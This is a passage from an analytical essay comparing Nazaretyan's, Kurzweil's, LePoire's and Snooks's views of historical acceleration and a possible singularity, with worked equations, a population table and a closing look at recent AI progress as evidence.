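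He suspected the need was built into the brain. He wrote in 2013 that after a long time without fear or anger, the neurons that produce these feelings become easier to excite, and people begin to look for conflicts that justify the feelings. Sport, art and computer games provide a substitute, but people eventually grow bored and want passions that are "not for fun". He thought merging with machines might remove this need.

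Nazaretyan proposed a common cause as an alternative to a common enemy. He cited experiments in social psychology in which joint work held groups together without an opponent. He also pointed to the Cold War, when states avoided nuclear war and agreed to ban nuclear tests in the air, underwater and in space because they all faced the same danger.

The Cold War example doesn't fully support Nazaretyan's claim that humanity must outgrow loyalties to nation, class and religion. He maintained that a mind with such attachments could never become planetary. But the governments that signed the test ban remained enemies, with opposed ideologies and missiles aimed at each other, and they cooperated out of self-interest and fear. If those motives were enough to get through the most dangerous decades of the century, survival may depend more on reliable agreements between hostile groups than on an end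 to the groups.

Nazaretyan became more pessimistic in his last years. In 2003, like the British astronomer Martin Rees, he gave civilization an even chance of surviving the 21st century. By 2017 he considered that estimate too optimistic, but he gave no new figure. He dated the turn for the worse to 2011, after which he saw less capable leaders, a disregard for international law and a growing taste for small wars.

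In 2018 Nazaretyan judged nuclear war considerably less probable than in the 1950s and 1960s, because people had adjusted to the danger. He was more afraid of new technologies that become cheaper every year and pass from governments to fanatics or fools. This is a problem for his own formula, because if one person can cause a catastrophe, the average level of restraint in a society no longer determines whether it survives, and even a large rise in $R$ might not be enough.

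His practical proposal was cosmopolitan education. The 2018 article, which grew out of an invitation from the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, recommends an international network of clubs and public universities, possibly under UNESCO. Students would first study megahistory, then how societies adapted or failed to adapt to their own technology, and finally the possible futures, with exercises meant to show that people can find solidarity and meaning without an enemy. He wanted to attract politicians by appealing to their ambition, since the first to campaign on humanity's common future might win international support. Preparation would take about half a year, and the full campaign could start a year after that.

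The plan is modest compared with the danger he described. Courses can change what people believe about nations and religions, but Nazaretyan traced the craving for enemies to the structure of the brain, and he conceded that most people had never been very ready to adopt ideals that didn't involve an enemy.

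## How his reading differs from Kurzweil's and from the slowdown view

Nazaretyan hoped that education would teach people enough restraint to survive their own technology. Ray Kurzweil, whose name Nazaretyan attached to the same curve, expects technology to change people by joining their minds to machines.

### Kurzweil's chart and dates

The chart "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plots the milestones of life and technology, with the time since each milestone on one axis and the time until the next on the other. The more recent the milestone, the shorter the time until the next. Kurzweil explains this by a "law of accelerating returns", in which each advance provides better tools for making the next one.

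Kurzweil chose 2045 by extending trends in computing power to the year in which, he calculated, new machine intelligence would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He expects AI to match people by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that it will then "do everything that any human being can do". He also expects people to multiply their own intelligence by merging with it. In 2010 he put the accuracy of his past predictions at 86 per cent, though some independent estimates are much lower. A mistake in the list of milestones would not affect Kurzweil's dates, but it could change Nazaretyan's, which he took from the curve.

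Kurzweil also held that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years. He estimated that the achievements of the whole 20th century would fit into 20 years at the pace of 2000, and that the next two steps would take 14 years and then seven. The historian Michael Bess argues in *Appendix L* that this soon becomes absurd. It would if the periods kept halving, because 14, 7, 3.5 and so on add up to 28 years, which means infinite progress by 2028.

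But a rate that doubles every ten years behaves differently. If one measures progress in years at the pace of 2000, the amount achieved in the $T$ years after 2000 is:

$$\int_0^T 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/10} - 1\right)$$

Setting this equal to 20, 40, 60 and so on gives successive periods of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The first two are close to Kurzweil's figures. The later ones shrink by less and less, and their sum grows without limit, so they never reach zero.

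Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, points out that Kurzweil correctly explained the mathematical singularity, with a graph, a few pages after his countdown chart, but did not notice that the chart had the same hyperbolic shape. Kurzweil then turned to the astronomers' sense of the word. *Book review* (2009), in the journal *Industrial Robot*, describes his Singularity as an "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. On an exponential curve, change in 2045 would be enormous but finite. Nazaretyan concluded that the pattern had to break because a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in finite time.

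### The runaway loop

Many people use "the singularity" for another idea, that AI will improve itself in a runaway loop. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed it in the 1960s. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one, which could do the same. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that the most common model of this loop is hyperbolic. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine's intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months and reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months. At 18 months the curve becomes vertical.

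This has the same mathematical form as Panov's series, but it describes the ability of machines rather than the frequency of planetary upheavals. Kurzweil's account doesn't depend on such a sudden loop. He puts 16 years between human-level AI and the Singularity, and he expects people to merge with the machines, whereas Good expected machines to leave people far behind.

Nazaretyan had the chance to consider the runaway loop in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2014), his *Minds and Machines* review of a volume of essays. The volume's contents page, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists chapters on artificial superintelligence, several of them followed by a critic's reply. His review has only two references, Kurzweil's 2005 book and his own *Nonlinear Future*.

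Nazaretyan does not discuss runaway self-improvement in his articles of 2013, 2017 and 2018, although it matters for his law of techno-humanitarian balance. If a machine's power grew a thousandfold in 18 months, a society would have almost no time to develop matching restraints.

### What Nazaretyan borrowed and what he rejected

Nazaretyan treated Kurzweil as an ally and counted him among the discoverers of the acceleration. In 2018 he wrote that "exponential technologies", a favourite phrase of Kurzweil's followers, could overcome most of the threats people expected, including energy shortages and the build-up of harmful mutations. He also wanted Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in Silicon Valley, to help prepare the courses for his own education programme. He regretted that people who studied the future had so little contact with people who studied the deep past.

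Nazaretyan disagreed with Kurzweil about what drives change. In Kurzweil's account one success leads to the next, whereas Nazaretyan argued that success damages the conditions that made it possible, and that a society moves on because its old ways have stopped working. He wrote that progress had never been a way "from the worse to the better", only an alternative to destruction. Without naming Kurzweil, he criticized forecasts of "cloudless progress" and insisted that every technology that removes a danger brings new ones.

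Panov's list gives some support to both Nazaretyan and Kurzweil. Farming fits Nazaretyan's pattern if hunters had run out of game. The computer fits Kurzweil's idea of tools that help to build better tools, and it is harder to link to the exhaustion of an earlier way of life.

AI plays a smaller part in Nazaretyan's account than in Kurzweil's, where it brings about the transition. Nazaretyan thought a partly artificial mind was necessary for reaching the cosmic stage but did not guarantee it. In 2013 he hoped that merging with machines would keep people's long-term goals stable, and he made fun of futurologists who imagined the merger with horror or with "masochistic delight". He argued that intelligence carries the memory of the disasters through which it developed and would keep it in a new body.

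By 2017 Nazaretyan was less confident, and suspected that a combined human and machine mind might need an enemy, as people do. This doubt is hard to avoid on his own premises, because a mind that inherits humanity's hard-won restraint can also inherit its hatreds. Today's AI models learn from human writing that contains plenty of both.

The two men also gave different advice. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) expects people to transform life on Earth profoundly for the better. He writes that "diligent people" will reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030, the point at which medicine adds at least a year to life expectancy every year. A person can try to live that long without anyone else's cooperation, but Nazaretyan's remedy works only if very many people, including political leaders, outgrow their loyalties to nation, class and religion.

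In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, Anna Sarosiek (2025) objects that Kurzweil treats moral problems as engineering problems. He includes a dialogue with a sceptic named Cassandra, but merely reassures her when she raises worries. Sarosiek fears that only a privileged few would get the new abilities, and that states or companies could monitor the thoughts of people connected to machines. Nazaretyan's law leads to a similar worry, since connecting people to machines would increase the power of whoever controlled the connection without necessarily increasing their restraint.

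### A bend in the curve

Korotayev, Modis and the American researcher David LePoire expect change to slow gradually after the singularity point, without a leap or a collapse. Panov himself began to study the slowing of science and technology soon after he calculated his date, a fact that Korotayev says Nazaretyan missed.

LePoire's model is the logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

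While $N$ is far below its limit $K$, it grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest when $N$ reaches half of $K$, then slows. LePoire stresses that people have made only half of the discoveries by that point, so much change is still to come. He expects change to slow because of expensive energy, limited resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physical science and the cost of looking after the environment.

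A logistic curve starts as an exponential, so a single one cannot explain billions of years of hyperbolic growth. *Fresh Look at the Global History*, Harper's (2020) review of a collection edited by Korotayev and LePoire, describes one contributor's solution, a chain of logistic curves, each leading to the next, inside one large logistic curve. But enough small curves can fit almost any history, so a good fit would not prove that the large curve has passed its midpoint.

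The best evidence that a hyperbola can end quietly comes from world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population since AD 1 had followed a simple formula. In Korotayev's rounded version, with $N$ in millions, it is:

$$N = \frac{215{,}000}{2027 - t}$$

Von Foerster and his colleagues put their exact end date in the title of their article, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". According to Korotayev, they meant that the growth pattern of many centuries was about to end, not that the population would become infinite. The table compares the formula with rounded estimates of the actual population.

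| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 30.7 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 107.5 | 8.2 |

Population began to depart from the hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, half a century before the predicted doomsday, which passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The usual explanation of the hyperbola is a feedback loop in which more people produced more inventions and the inventions fed more people. The loop broke because richer and better-educated families chose to have fewer children. The pattern ended without a catastrophe or a move into space, so Nazaretyan cannot safely infer a dramatic turning point from the end of a hyperbola.

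But growth can leave a hyperbola and still speed up. After world population left its hyperbola, the number of people added each year kept rising until about 1990. The pace of history could likewise fall behind Panov's curve and still increase. If no new transitions came soon enough after 1991, that would show only that the hyperbola had ended. To show a slowdown, historians would also have to find that the intervals between transitions were getting longer.

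Korotayev supports this stronger claim by citing studies in which economic growth and innovation have slowed in recent decades. But he also co-wrote a forecast that puts the main slowdown much later. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) fit a hyperbola to 40,000 years of technological change and get a singularity in the early 22nd century. They expect technological change to accelerate powerfully after the 2030s and slow around the end of the century, with the ageing of the world's population first speeding it up and later holding it back. The two forecasts can be reconciled if the recent slowdown is temporary, but then it isn't evidence of a permanent one.

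The slowdown view is more hopeful than Nazaretyan's in one respect, because slower technological change would give restraint more time to catch up. It also allows for his cosmic stage. In Harper's summary of Panov's later work, science shifts from discovery to application, scientists working with AI become the new source of discoveries, and humanity goes on to colonize space. Korotayev and LePoire write in *The Singularity in Big History* that researchers still disagree about whether change will speed up, slow down, flatten out or collapse.

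### Snooks against the vertical

Nazaretyan named the "Snooks–Panov vertical" partly after Graeme Snooks, but Snooks rejected the idea of a singularity altogether. In the title of his chapter in the same collection, Snooks asks whether the singularity is a scientific concept or "the metaphysical construct of historicism", the belief that history follows laws towards a destined end. According to Harper, Snooks argued from detailed data that the long-term trend is exponential, not hyperbolic. An exponential curve, unlike a hyperbolic one, never becomes vertical.

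The disagreement may partly depend on what one puts on the horizontal axis. By Snooks's rule, with its factor of 3, the durations of the great transformations fall exponentially when plotted against their number but produce a hyperbola when plotted against the date. After a transformation that lasted $L$ years, all the later ones together would last:

$$\frac{L}{3} + \frac{L}{9} + \frac{L}{27} + \dots = \frac{L}{2}$$

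The rule therefore does imply a singularity if it continues for ever. Snooks could consistently reject the singularity by denying that it does.

### The test from artificial intelligence

AI has advanced quickly since most of these forecasts appeared. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply, and the best scores on difficult tests have risen. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of expert questions from many fields. The best model scored 8 per cent at the time, and later models have done much better.

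This is strong evidence that technology did not slow in every field, and it came before the 2030s, when Grinin and colleagues expected the new acceleration. It is weaker evidence against an overall slowdown, since other fields may have slowed while AI sped up.

AI could affect those other fields by doing research. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In semiconductors, research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and only huge increases in staff and money kept chips improving on schedule. But AI can now supply some of the research labour, such as writing software and helping to prove new theorems.

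If AI systems can do the work of additional researchers, the feedback loop that broke when families became smaller could restart. Chips and electricity would still limit it, as one would expect from LePoire's argument about energy.

The evidence bears most directly on Kurzweil, because his dates are forecasts about AI. His prediction for 2029 looks far more plausible than it did in 2005. His prediction for 2045, a billionfold increase in intelligence, requires much more. That is about thirty doublings, so if it began from human level in 2029, intelligence would have to double about every six months. Falling costs do not show that this will happen, because AI can become cheaper to use without becoming more intelligent. If costs fall by the same factor every year, the decline is exponential, as Kurzweil would expect. It would point to a hyperbola only if that factor kept growing.

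Panov's curve measures how often life or society reorganizes across the whole planet. Cheaper AI does not add an event to his list, just as cheaper books after 1500 did not. AI may well become a transition if later historians rank it with printing or steam, but that would still be one event. AI would put history back on the hyperbola only if it set off several reorganizations at ever shorter intervals, perhaps first of work and then of human biology, and historians counted them as separate transitions rather than stages of one.
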